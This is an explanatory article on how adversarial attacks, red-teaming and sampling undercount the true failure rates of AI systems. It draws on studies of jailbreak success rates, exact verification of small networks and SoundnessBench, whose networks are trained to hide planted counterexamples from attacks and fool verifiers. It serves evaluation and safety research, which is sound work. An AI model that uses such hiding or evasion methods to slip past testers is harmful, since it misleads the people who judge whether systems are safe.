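# How much incomplete adversarial search underestimates an AI system's true failure rate

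## What a search can and cannot show about a failure rate

Adversarial search means deliberately looking for inputs that make an AI system fail. Developers and outside testers use it to judge whether a system is reliable or safe enough to release. An attack, in the technical sense, is a program that alters an input until the system gives a wrong or forbidden output. A fuzzer feeds software large numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. A red team is a group of people, often aided by other AI systems, who try to provoke bad behaviour. The simplest method is random sampling, in which testers draw inputs at random, run the system on them and count the failures.

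A failure here means an output or action that breaks a stated requirement when the system is given an input the test allows. An input that causes a failure is called a counterexample. For an image classifier, the requirement is usually that the label stays correct, and the allowed inputs are all images that differ from a given picture by at most a small amount ε, called the perturbation radius. For a language model, the requirement might be that it never gives instructions for making a dangerous chemical, and the allowed inputs might be every possible wording of the request.

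Suppose a search finds counterexamples for 20 of 100 test cases, and a tester confirms that each input is within the rules and each output breaks the requirement. Then at least 20 cases fail, and this count is a lower bound because a better search could find more. The search doesn't establish that the other 80 cases are free of failures, since it may have looked in the wrong places or stopped too early. In practice, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), red-teaming regularly fails to identify failures before deployment, and organisations then have to decide what to do based on "partial or negative assurance".

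### Two failure rates

People use "failure rate" for two quantities that can differ greatly. The worst-case failure rate is the share of test cases for which at least one allowed input makes the system fail. The frequency failure rate is the probability of failure on an input drawn from a stated distribution, such as the inputs seen in ordinary use.

A chatbot might give a forbidden answer on 1 in 10,000 ordinary queries. Its frequency rate is then 0.01%, and a tester who samples 500 ordinary queries has about a 95% chance of seeing no failures. Another tester might start with 500 forbidden requests and search for a wording that gets each one answered. Such a wording could exist for all 500, in which case the same chatbot's worst-case rate is 100%. Both rates can be correct because ordinary users almost never type the wordings that an attacker searches for.

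Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, measured a gap of this type. They randomly changed the spelling and capitalisation of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and sent the altered versions to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. They estimated from a fitted distribution that the average attempt succeeded about 3% of the time. Within 1,000 attempts, 88% of the requests had produced at least one harmful response. The 3% is a frequency rate under the attacker's distribution of garbled prompts, not under ordinary use. The 88% is a count from an incomplete search, so more attempts or a better attack could raise it. The success rate also varied a lot between requests. If every request had carried the same 3% chance per attempt, practically all of them would have produced a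 harmful response within 1,000 attempts.

Those figures depend on the judge, the person or program that decides whether an output counts as a failure. When Feng and colleagues used a different automated judge on the same attack and model, the figure rose from 88% to 98%. Anyone can check an image classifier's counterexample by comparing the pixels and reading the label. For a language model, however, a lenient judge can raise the count above the true number of failures, in which case it is no longer a lower bound.

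A small frequency rate is not necessarily reassuring even when nobody attacks. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the probability that a fixed query draws out the unwanted behaviour when the model answers it once. If that probability is pᵢ for query i, the chance of at least one failure in n queries is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If every pᵢ is 1 in 10,000, this comes to 63% after 10,000 queries and more than 99.9% after 100,000. Jones and colleagues call this aggregate risk, and distinguish it from worst-query risk, the largest single pᵢ among the n queries. They also warn that a search which optimises for a bad behaviour can turn up instances too rare ever to occur in use, and can miss real ones by working on the wrong part of the input or by getting stuck.

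### Certificates and the bracket

For some systems, it is possible to prove that there are no failures. A certificate is a proof that no allowed input in a stated region makes the system fail. A complete method, given enough time, either finds a failure or proves there is none. Attacks, fuzzers, red teams and sampling are incomplete searches, which can find failures but cannot prove there are none.

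The difference is easiest to see as an optimisation problem, which is how Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, set it out. For an image with correct label y and some other label y′, consider the margin

f(x)_y − f(x)_y′,

the amount by which the network's score for the right label beats its score for the wrong one. Minimise this over every x within radius ε. If the minimum is positive for every wrong label, no allowed change can alter the answer. An attack tries particular values of x. Each value it tries gives a margin at or above the minimum, so a negative margin is a counterexample, while a string of positive ones leaves the minimum unknown. A complete method finds the minimum, or at least its sign. The price is time: the problem is NP-complete, and in the worst case the running time of these algorithms grows exponentially with the size of the network.

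Cheaper programs, which the literature calls incomplete verifiers, compute a number that is guaranteed to lie below the minimum margin. If that number is positive, the image has its certificate. If it is not, Li and colleagues point out, either the network really does fail there or the method was too loose to prove otherwise. The error therefore runs the opposite way from an attack's. Attacks undercount failures, and the cases a verifier leaves uncertified overcount them. Together they give a bracket:

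**failures found ≤ true worst-case failure rate ≤ share of cases not certified**

Suppose an attack succeeds on 20 of 100 images, a verifier certifies 70, and 10 remain unresolved. The true worst-case failure rate is then between 20% and 30%. The 10 unresolved images are not a random sample, because they are the ones on which the attack did not succeed and which the verifier could not certify. There is therefore no good basis for narrowing the range by assuming that they fail at the same rate as the 90 resolved images, which would add about two failures.

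In practice, the bracket around a true failure rate can be tight or very wide. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, applied a complete method to small networks that read handwritten digits. For one network, at ε = 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, they found counterexamples for 4.38% of test images and certificates for all the rest, so the true rate was exactly 4.38%. For another network at the same radius, they found counterexamples for 14.36% of images and certificates for all but 30.81%, so the true rate could be as high as 30.81%, more than twice the rate found. The gap remained because they limited the method to 1,200 seconds per image. As they note, a complete method with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one. An older verifier had already certified 372 of the images on which theirs ran out of time. Combining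 the two sets of proofs would lower the upper bound to about 27% of the 10,000 test images.

Verifiers have become much faster since then, but the upper bound on the failure rate often remains loose. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, writes that verifiers still fail to produce certificates in reasonable time for networks trained against attacks, which is the usual way to make a network hard to attack. Without a verifier, no input has a certificate, so the upper bound is 100%.

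### Recall and miss rate

Recall is the share of existing failures that a search finds, and the miss rate is one minus recall. In the example of 100 images, suppose a complete method later finds that 4 of the 10 unresolved images fail. The attack had already found 20 failures, so the true count is 24 and the attack's miss rate is 4/24, or 17%.

That figure makes the attack look better than it is if the classifier already gets some unaltered images wrong. These clean errors belong in the worst-case failure rate because an unaltered image is an allowed input (the change has size zero), but finding them takes no skill. If 5 of the 20 are clean errors, the attack had 19 failures to look for and found 15, a miss rate of 21%. The table gives the same calculation for other outcomes among the unresolved images.

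| Failures among the 10 unresolved images | True failures | Miss rate without clean errors | Miss rate with clean errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0/15 = 0% | 0/20 = 0% |
| 4 | 24 | 4/19 = 21% | 4/24 = 17% |
| 10 | 30 | 10/25 = 40% | 10/30 = 33% |

Whether to count clean errors, meaning unaltered images that the classifier gets wrong, matters far more for an inaccurate classifier. One network that Tjeng and colleagues tested on small colour photographs got 72.93% of the unaltered images wrong. Projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly steps towards higher loss while staying within the radius, raised the failures to 76.52%, and the complete method found 77.29%. PGD therefore missed 1% of the known failures with clean errors included, and 18% with them excluded. The second figure is the informative one about PGD, so miss rates from here on exclude clean errors unless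 labelled otherwise.

Even the 18% is a lower bound, because the complete method ran out of time on 0.31% of the images and some of those may fail too. The problem is much worse when the only available comparison is another incomplete search. That comparison gives a relative miss rate, which is usually too low because it is measured against the failures the stronger search found instead of all the failures that exist. In the example, if a stronger attack found only 2 of the 4 missed images, the first attack's relative miss rate would be 2/17, or 12%, when its true miss rate is 21%.

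### The rule of three

Random sampling has one advantage over an attack. When it finds nothing, it still gives an upper bound on the frequency rate. The standard formula is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in 1983 and which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained to surgeons who were reporting operations without a single death. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p still compatible with a clean run, at 95% confidence, makes that chance exactly 5%:

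(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. The approximation is good above about 30 trials, and even at n = 20 it gives 15%, compared with the exact 14%. Eypasch and colleagues applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from a major vascular injury. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series.

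The same arithmetic applies to AI tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a system produces no harmful output in 520 prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark, its harm rate could still be as high as 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no harmful output.

The bound holds only if the trials are independent, and often they are not. Benchmarks often contain many prompts written from one template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. With 10 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 among them, the usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9, so 520 prompts count as roughly 274 and the bound nearly doubles. Kaur treats this only as an approximation. If an expert sends a hundred probes and adapts each to the last reply, they count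 as one trial.

A failure rate also depends on what counts as a trial. A rate per prompt is different from a rate per response, and most benchmarks draw very few responses per prompt. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, drew 100 responses to each prompt in a calibration run and found failures in about 5.5% of them, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove chance from the model's choice of words. The study also found that differences across four models barely showed at three samples or fewer but became substantial with repeated sampling.

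Two other limits remain however large n is. First, the bound holds only for the distribution the tester sampled. If all failures lie in a region of inputs that the test almost never reaches but real users almost always reach, the test can find no failures even though the system fails nearly every time in use. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. (Real attack traffic could be closer to the benchmarks, but no public collection is large enough to check.) Second, the bound doesn't apply to the worst-case rate, because an attacker chooses inputs instead of sampling them. A wording that appears once in a billion ordinary queries barely affects the frequency rate, but it is enough to make its test case count as a failure in the worst-case rate.

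### Four yardsticks

Measuring a search's recall takes some independent knowledge of the failures it should have found. There are four places to get it.

1. **An exact method.** A complete method, run on the same cases, gives the true miss rate. Its running time confines it mostly to small systems.
2. **A stronger search.** This could be a newer attack, a larger budget or more skilled people. It works on systems of any size, but it gives only a relative miss rate.
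3. **Planted failures.** Someone puts a failure into a system on purpose and then sees whether the search finds it. Recall on the planted failures is exact, and the open question is whether natural ones are equally easy to find. A close relative is what Kaur calls a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Laboratories routinely build such models, she writes, but almost never report how often their tests catch them.
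4. **Later large-scale use.** Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries, against the billions a day that Jones and colleagues give for deployed language models, so failures that testing missed can surface after release. This yardstick bears on the frequency rate more than on the worst case, and it registers only the failures that somebody notices and records.

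## Small networks whose failures were counted exactly

For small image classifiers, a complete method can determine whether each test image has an adversarial example, and therefore exactly how many failures an attack missed. Tjeng and colleagues did this for several networks that classify handwritten digits, and compared the counts with those from the attack PGD. On four networks of the same design, PGD missed about 11%, 18%, 21% and 43% of the failures. Later experiments suggest that much of this shortfall came from using a weak version of PGD, but stronger versions still missed some failures.

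### Turning a network into inequalities

The method works on ReLU networks. Each layer of such a network computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, and most units then apply the rectified linear function (ReLU), y = max(x, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. A solver handles the weighted sums easily because they are linear. The ReLUs are harder because each can be either active (y = x) or inactive (y = 0).

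Tjeng and colleagues write the whole network as a mixed-integer program, a list of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose that, for every image within ε of the original, the input x to some unit lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u. If u is at most zero, the unit is always inactive, and if l is at least zero, it is always active. Such a unit is called stable, and one linear equation describes it. An unstable unit has l below zero and u above it. For each of these, the program gets an extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

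y ≥ x, y ≥ 0, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a).

With a = 1, the first and last inequalities force y = x. With a = 0, the second and third force y = 0. The inequalities also rule out the wrong choice of a. For example, if l = −2, u = 3 and x = 1, setting a = 0 would require y to be at most 0 and at least 1, so a must be 1 and y must be 1, the ReLU's output.

The program also requires every pixel to stay within ε of its original value and inside the valid range, and some wrong label to score higher than the right one. If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, the pixel values are a counterexample. If it proves that no such values exist, the image is certified. Every image ends up in one of these two groups, barring software bugs and time limits.

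Once all the a's are fixed, the problem is a linear program, which is quick to solve. But k unstable units allow 2ᵏ combinations of a's. The solver avoids trying them all by letting some of the a's take any value between 0 and 1. Every solution to the original problem also solves this looser one, so if the looser problem has no solution, the solver can discard all the combinations it covers at once.

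The search finishes in practice because many units are stable. The main test case was LPd-CNN-A, Tjeng and colleagues' name for a small convolutional network trained to minimise a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. It has 4,804 ReLUs, but at ε = 0.1 only about 121 were unstable for a typical image. The bounds also ruled out between six and seven of the nine wrong labels before the search began. For more than 95% of the images, the solver never had to branch on a binary variable a. It took an average of 3.5 seconds per image, and about ten hours on eight processors for the full set of 10,000.

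The difficulty of verifying a network depends less on its number of units than on how many of them are unstable. Another network with the same layout, trained on counterexamples generated by PGD, had about 546 unstable units per image. The solver took 136 seconds per image and left 300 images unresolved. De Palma describes the same difficulty for current verifiers. Exact counts therefore come mostly from networks whose training made them easy to verify, and PGD may perform better or worse on others.

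### PGD against the exact count

Tjeng and colleagues examined four versions of LPd-CNN-A, each trained and tested at a single perturbation radius. For all four, the solver determined whether each image could be misclassified under some perturbation within that radius. The table's failure percentages include clean errors (images misclassified without any perturbation), but the last two columns exclude them.

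| Radius ε | Clean errors | Failures PGD found | All failures | Images PGD missed, of 10,000 | PGD's miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 27 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 114 | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 309 | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 976 | 43% |

At ε = 0.1, for example, 4.38 − 1.89 = 2.49% of the images failed only after an alteration. PGD missed failures on 0.27% of all images, which is 0.27/2.49 = 11% of the failures that needed an alteration. If the clean errors were included, the four miss rates would be about half as high, at 6%, 11%, 12% and 20%.

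The solver's exact count includes every failure that PGD found. The table alone isn't enough to show that attacks miss more as the radius grows, because each row is a different network, and the network for ε = 0.4 gets a quarter of the unaltered images wrong.

PGD's miss rate varied from network to network in the same study. For a plain network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained with PGD's counterexamples, the count was also exact and PGD missed 12%. For a larger convolutional network at ε = 0.3, PGD missed at least 34%, compared with 21% for LPd-CNN-A at the same radius. For the network with 300 unresolved images, PGD succeeded on 314 images and missed between 11 and 311 others, which gives a miss rate of 3% if none of the unresolved images fail and 50% if all of them do.

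Tjeng and colleagues do not report how many steps or random restarts they gave PGD in this comparison. Their appendix lists PGD settings only for training some of the networks. The miss rates in the table therefore come from one unspecified version of the attack.

### The images that neither method had settled

The exact counts can also test the simple guess that images left unresolved by both the attack and the verifier fail as often as the resolved ones.

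For LPd-CNN-A, the solver settled every image that PGD and the earlier verifier had left open. The table uses the best earlier upper bound for each network, which Tjeng and colleagues list next to their own.

| Radius ε | PGD's lower bound | Earlier upper bound | Unresolved images | Share of unresolved that fail | Share of resolved that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 5.82% | 171 | 16% | 4% |
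| 0.2 | 9.54% | 17.50% | 796 | 14% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 35.03% | 1,233 | 25% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 62.49% | 2,327 | 42% | 51% |

The guess would have been nearly right at ε = 0.3, too high at 0.4, and too low by a factor of almost four at 0.1. In all four cases most of the unresolved images were safe, so the true failure count was closer to the attack's count than to the verifier's. This reflects the looseness of the earlier verifier as much as the strength of PGD. A tighter verifier would have certified many of the safe images, leaving fewer unresolved images and a higher share of failures among them.

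### Why the misses lie near the edge

PGD begins at a random point inside the allowed region and climbs towards higher loss. It can stop on a local peak where the network still gives the right label, even though a higher peak elsewhere would have produced a failure. Tjeng and colleagues describe this in terms of basins of attraction. The basin of a counterexample is the set of starting points from which the climb leads to it. If the basins of all the counterexamples fill a share b of the allowed region, one random start succeeds with probability b, and k independent starts all fail with probability

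(1 − b)ᵏ.

With b = 10%, ten starts all miss the basin 35% of the time. With b = 1%, they all miss it 90% of the time, and it takes about 300 starts to bring that down to 5%. A few restarts will therefore often find a moderately small basin but rarely a tiny one.

The size of the basins should depend on how close the nearest counterexample is. If an image has a counterexample at distance 0.02 and the attack may go as far as 0.1, a large part of the allowed region probably produces failures. If the nearest one is at 0.099, only a sliver in one corner may produce them. To check this, Tjeng and colleagues used the solver to find the exact minimum distance for each vulnerable image, grouped the images by that distance, and recorded how often PGD succeeded from a single random start. PGD succeeded on nearly all images with a close counterexample, and its success rate dropped sharply as the minimum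 distance approached ε.

They also found that, at the same minimum distance, PGD usually did worse on networks trained for a larger radius. The higher miss rates at larger radii therefore come partly from the networks themselves, which made counterexamples harder to reach, and not only from having more images near the edge.

Tjeng and colleagues point out that, because of this pattern, a network could look robust under PGD while having a great many counterexamples, if most of them lie just inside the allowed radius. A developer who trains many models and keeps the one with the fewest PGD failures may unintentionally be selecting partly for models on which PGD performs badly.

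Even an attack that is thorough by ordinary standards can miss a failure in a small network. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) ran PGD on an image of a handwritten "eight" for 200 steps from each of 10 random starts, with ε = 0.1. The network still classified the worst image PGD found as an "eight". An exhaustive search then found another image within the same radius that the network classified as a "two". A tester who relied on PGD would have counted the original image as safe.

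### Faulty gradients and how much repairs recover

Another problem, besides small basins, is that the gradient PGD computes can be misleading. PGD uses the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, to choose each step. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2020) traced many failed attacks to three causes unrelated to robustness.

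One is zero loss: the usual loss function gets close to zero when the network scores the right label far above all the others. The gradient then becomes so small that rounding erases it or turns it into noise, and the attack has no direction to follow. Large weights alone can cause this. For example, multiplying all the final scores by ten leaves every label unchanged but widens the margins and shrinks the loss. Lee and Chandrakasan's most effective remedy was to compute the loss against the second most likely label instead of the right one, which makes the loss large again.

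Another cause is that ReLUs are not differentiable at zero, where their slope jumps from 0 to 1. The gradient reflects only the units that are active for the current image, so it becomes less accurate as the attack changes the image and units switch on or off. In a small network for colour photographs, a single step of 8/255 switched about 8% of the ReLUs and 21% of the max-pooling units, which pass on the largest of several inputs. To address this, Lee and Chandrakasan replaced the ReLU with a smooth curve when computing the gradient, but still tested the results on the real network.

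This problem is most extreme in binarised networks, whose units output only +1 or −1. Each unit is a step function, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. A gradient-based attack therefore gets no useful gradient from the real network and must use one from a smooth approximation. A complete method needs no gradient because it can represent each step as a choice between two values.

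The last cause is stopping the attack too early. One network, trained with an unusually strong penalty on large weights, appeared to withstand a five-step attack on 7.11% of the images. With 100 steps, that figure fell below 0.1%.

Tjeng and colleagues had already examined three of the networks that Lee and Chandrakasan attacked, so the two studies can be combined to see how much the repairs change the miss rate. The miss rates in the table are measured against the failures that the complete method found, excluding clean errors. In the last two columns, both versions of PGD have the same number of attempts.

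| Network and radius | PGD as run by Tjeng and colleagues | PGD with five random starts | PGD with repaired gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger digit network, ε = 0.3 | 34% | 24% | 11% |
| Small colour-photo network, ε = 2/255 | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Residual colour-photo network, ε = 8/255 | 18% | 18% | 3% |

On the digit network, a better-run attack cut the miss rate by two thirds. On the colour-photo networks, the plain attacks in the two studies performed almost identically, and only the repairs lowered the miss rate. The complete method ran out of time on a few images for each network. If the networks fail on all of those images, the repaired attack's miss rates are 12%, 12% and 10%, so the 3% is the least certain figure in the table.

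Lee and Chandrakasan also retrained LPd-CNN-A for ε = 0.4, the setting in which PGD had missed 43%, and found by exact count that the new network failed on 47.60% of the images. Plain PGD with five starts found 45.04%, and repaired PGD found 45.91%. The repairs therefore reduced the gap from 2.56 to 1.69 percentage points, or by about a third. If the retrained network's clean error was close to the original's 26%, the miss rate fell from roughly 12% to 8%. Because this was a new network, the attack may not be the only reason for the difference from 43%, but the digit network in the table, which was the same in both studies, also suggests that the attack contributed. Lee and Chandrakasan suggest that the remaining gap may have other causes they did not identify.

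Gowal and colleagues provide a further check on how attack effort affects the share of failures missed. They trained digit networks in much the same way as LPd-CNN-A and attacked them with 200 steps and 10 restarts. At radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, PGD missed at most 6%, 8% and 6% of the failures, compared with 11%, 18% and 21% in the study by Tjeng and colleagues. However, the same attack may have missed up to 21%, 30% and 34% of the failures at radii of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on a network trained with interval bound propagation, a method that passes a range of possible values through each layer. These miss rates are upper bounds because Gowal and colleagues counted an image as a failure whenever their solver could not settle it. The true rates could be a good deal lower.

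A single correction factor for PGD would be hard to defend, because the known upper bound on its miss rate is 6% for one kind of network and 30% for another at the same radius and attack settings. Undercounting that varies between models can also distort comparisons between them. Lee and Chandrakasan trained a narrow network and a version 16 times wider. Under plain PGD, the wide version appeared about 10 percentage points more robust. After they repaired the attack, the difference was 0.4 points.

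### How much closer the nearest counterexample is

Counting failures at a fixed radius doesn't show how narrowly an attack missed. Another method is to use the attack to search for the smallest change that causes a failure, then compare the smallest one it finds with the true minimum.

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues measured the smallest changes that would fool a tiny digit-recognition network with three layers of 24 hidden units. They took 10 images and tried to make the network misread each one as each of the nine other digits, which gave 90 cases. They first ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest successful change. They then used a complete method to test whether a smaller change would work, halving the range of possible distances each time until they had the minimum to within 0.001. They repeated the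 experiment on a version of the network trained to resist attacks.

The attack came fairly close, with distances averaging about 12% above the minimum on both networks, measured by the largest change to any pixel. On the resistant network, the average was 0.211, against a true minimum of 0.193. Carlini and colleagues concluded that iterative attacks produce near-optimal results, which is fair for many purposes. But these averages cover only the cases the complete method finished, which were 81 of 90 on the resistant network and 38 of 90 on the ordinary one. The finished cases on the ordinary network were mostly those with close counterexamples, so the 12% may not hold for the rest.

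The average also hides some bad cases. In many of them, the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's result because the attack got stuck in a local minimum. When Carlini and colleagues moved the starting point slightly towards the true minimum, the attack found it. Moving the starting point at random did not help much, which is consistent with small basins.

When the attack did badly at turning an image into one digit, it often also did badly for other digits. For a picture of a "nine" on the resistant network, the true minimum was 21% to 47% below what the attack found, depending on the target digit. Aiming at all nine wrong labels therefore protects a tester less than nine independent attempts would.

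A stronger attack also often missed the smallest change that would cause a misclassification. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning and had already shown many published defences to be weaker than claimed. They ran it on the first 40 correctly classified test images for each of three digit networks with 512 to 1,536 ReLUs, and recorded the smallest successful change it found for each image. They then used their own complete method to search for smaller changes, lowering the allowed change 2% at a time. They found one in 53.3% of the 120 cases, and in those cases the average reduction was 26.3%, the median was 22% and the largest was 58%.

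These reductions may be too small, because the method stopped after 30 minutes if it had neither found a counterexample nor proved that none existed. It also searched only for images that produced the same wrong label as AutoAttack's best result, although an image with a different wrong label might have been closer. For the same reasons, AutoAttack's answer was not necessarily the minimum in the other 46.7% of cases.

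These distances can be roughly converted into miss rates. Suppose an attack needs a change of size 0.10 when 0.08 would be enough. At any radius from 0.08 up to just under 0.10, the image has a counterexample that the attack doesn't find. If the distances to the failing images' nearest counterexamples are spread evenly between 0 and ε, and the attack's relative error does not depend on the distance, then the miss rate equals the average fraction by which the attack's distances can be reduced.

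For AutoAttack on the networks of Wu and colleagues, this comes to 0.533 × 26.3%, or about 14%. For the Carlini–Wagner attack it is around 10%. These figures are in the same range as the measured miss rates for well-run PGD, which is mildly reassuring about both kinds of measurement. But the assumption of an even spread is doubtful. Training a network to resist changes up to ε may push many of its nearest counterexamples out towards ε, where attacks miss most, and the converted figures would then be too low. An attack that works at a fixed radius may also behave differently from one that minimises the distance.

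### Two networks that must fail together

Each search so far had to fool only one network. Gradient attacks did considerably worse when they had to fool two at once. This task matters for ensembles, groups of networks that classify an image jointly, because an ensemble helps only if its members rarely make mistakes on the same image.

Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022), in *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, trained ten small networks to read digits and ten to recognise items of clothing, each with a single hidden layer of 30 units. For every pair of networks on the same task, they took 200 images that all ten networks classified correctly and searched for an altered version that both networks in the pair got wrong. They searched at six radii per image, for a total of 108,000 searches, and ran each search with three gradient attacks of their own design and with a complete verifier.

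| Method | Shared failures, digits | Shared failures, clothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest gradient attack | 1,333 | 17,190 | 18,523 |
| Middle gradient attack | 3,886 | 21,245 | 25,131 |
| Strongest gradient attack | 5,574 | 22,129 | 27,703 |
| Verification | 16,826 | 33,152 | 49,978 |

The strongest attack missed 45% of the shared failures overall, 67% for digits and 33% for clothing. No clean errors need to be subtracted, because every search began from an image that both networks classified correctly. The true miss rates are probably slightly higher, since the verifier ran out of time on about 1% of the digit pairs.

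This is partly because the target is harder. An image that fools both networks has to be in both sets of counterexamples, and the overlap can be much smaller than either set. A step that raises the loss of one network may lower the loss of the other. But the attacks were also not especially strong. Amir and colleagues adapted them from a one-step attack and its iterative version, and each typically ran for a few seconds. Given how much restarts and repaired gradients helped elsewhere, a better attack would probably have found more.

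The undercount affected the comparison Amir and colleagues were using to decide which networks to combine. They compared two groups of five networks that classify digits by how often two members of a group could be made to fail together. The strongest attack found joint failures in about 17% of cases for one group and 7.5% for the other, while verification found them in 45% and 23%. The attack ranked the groups correctly, but it showed a difference of 9 percentage points when the real difference was 22. For two groups of networks that classify clothing, the attack's averages differed by only 0.01 points, while verification found a difference of 2 points.

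The same counts show that a tester who can compare an attack only with a stronger attack can underestimate how many failures it misses. The middle gradient attack appears to miss about 9% of the shared failures when compared with the strongest one, but it missed 50% when compared with verification.

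## Hidden counterexamples, and verifiers that fail

The comparisons so far assumed that a complete method's answers were correct. Those answers are hard to check when one verifier certifies an image and no other tool can confirm the proof or find a counterexample. This happened in 2023 at VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers. One tool, Marabou, certified every case in a set that tested vision transformers, which are image classifiers with the same type of design as language models. No competitor found a counterexample to any of them, but the proofs later turned out to be wrong because of problems with an outside solver.

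*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes this episode and tests verifiers on small networks trained to fail on chosen inputs that attacks would not find. Because the locations of these failures are known, the same networks also show how much the attacks missed.

### Training a network to hide a failure

The inputs are lists of 10, 25 or 75 random numbers with random labels, so the networks don't perform a real task. For each of 26 networks, Zhou and colleagues drew 20 inputs and planted a counterexample for 10 of them. To make each counterexample, they moved every number in the input up or down by 98% to 100% of the perturbation radius ε and assigned the result a wrong label. The planted point therefore lies near a corner of the allowed region.

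Training minimised the sum of two losses. The planting loss makes the network fail at each planted point. In simplified form, it is

max(0, score of right label − score of wrong label + 0.01).

This loss falls to zero once the wrong label leads by 0.01. Zhou and colleagues capped the lead because a larger one made the counterexample easier for attacks to find. The other loss comes from ordinary adversarial training. In each round, PGD searches around all 20 inputs, with up to 150 steps from each of up to 150 random starts, and training then corrects the network's outputs on the altered inputs.

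The two losses conflict because the planting loss creates a failure inside a region where adversarial training removes failures. Correcting the network on a new alteration often made it fail on older ones, so Zhou and colleagues kept up to 300 recent alterations of each input and trained on all of them. Across four test settings, the full method hid an average of between 5.8 and 10 of the ten counterexamples. It hid at most 1.2 without the cap on the lead, and none without the stored alterations.

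### What the attacks missed

All 260 planted points produced the wrong label after training. Zhou and colleagues then attacked each input with PGD, using 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack. The attacks found nothing for 206 of the 260 inputs with planted counterexamples, a miss rate of 79%, or 80% excluding two inputs that a network misclassified even when unaltered. The attacks also found nothing around the 260 inputs without planted counterexamples. An evaluator with only the attack results could not have distinguished those inputs from the 206 known to fail.

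The hidden counterexamples are extremely close to points that the network classifies correctly. Zhou and colleagues found that their average distance to the decision boundary was 0.00026 on a network with ε = 0.5 (about 0.05% of the radius) and 0.00073 on one with ε = 0.2 (about 0.4%). They used PGD to search for the nearest correctly classified point, so the true distances may be smaller.

The 79% figure shows how often attacks can miss counterexamples, but it is a poor guide to ordinary networks, where exact counts gave much lower miss rates for well-run attacks. Zhou and colleagues trained the networks behind that figure for 5,000 rounds to defeat PGD, on only 20 inputs each. When they used standard adversarial training without the memory, no planted counterexample stayed hidden, which suggests that failures this hard to find rarely arise by accident. Even with the full method, the attacks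 found at least nine of the ten planted counterexamples on three of the 26 networks. Still, a developer who trains a network against the same attack that evaluators later use comes closer to the conditions in this study.

### Verifiers that certified failing inputs

Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers, in seven versions, on the 206 hidden cases, with 100 seconds per case. Each case had a counterexample, so any certificate was false. The table shows their results as counts, converted from percentages. "Splitting" means dividing a hard problem into smaller ones, either by the state of the network's units or by regions of the input.

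| Verifier | False certificates | Hidden cases in supported networks | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on units | 10 | 206 | Average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | 206 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on units | 10 | 206 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | 206 | Average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | 206 | Tanh, vision transformer |
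| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 186 | None |
| PyRAT | 0 | 186 | None |

The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from the same bug in auto_LiRPA, a software library that both used to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer slides a window across its input and outputs the mean of the values inside the window at each step. The library treated every step as being as long as the window, which meant that neighbouring windows never overlapped. In these networks they did overlap, and the library produced wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown, although its developers suspect the link to an outside solver.

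Competitions usually check verifiers against one another, but two verifiers that depend on the same faulty library can agree on a false proof. A false proof also makes an attack's miss rate look lower than it is, because the evaluator records a real failure as safe and leaves it out of the count of known failures.

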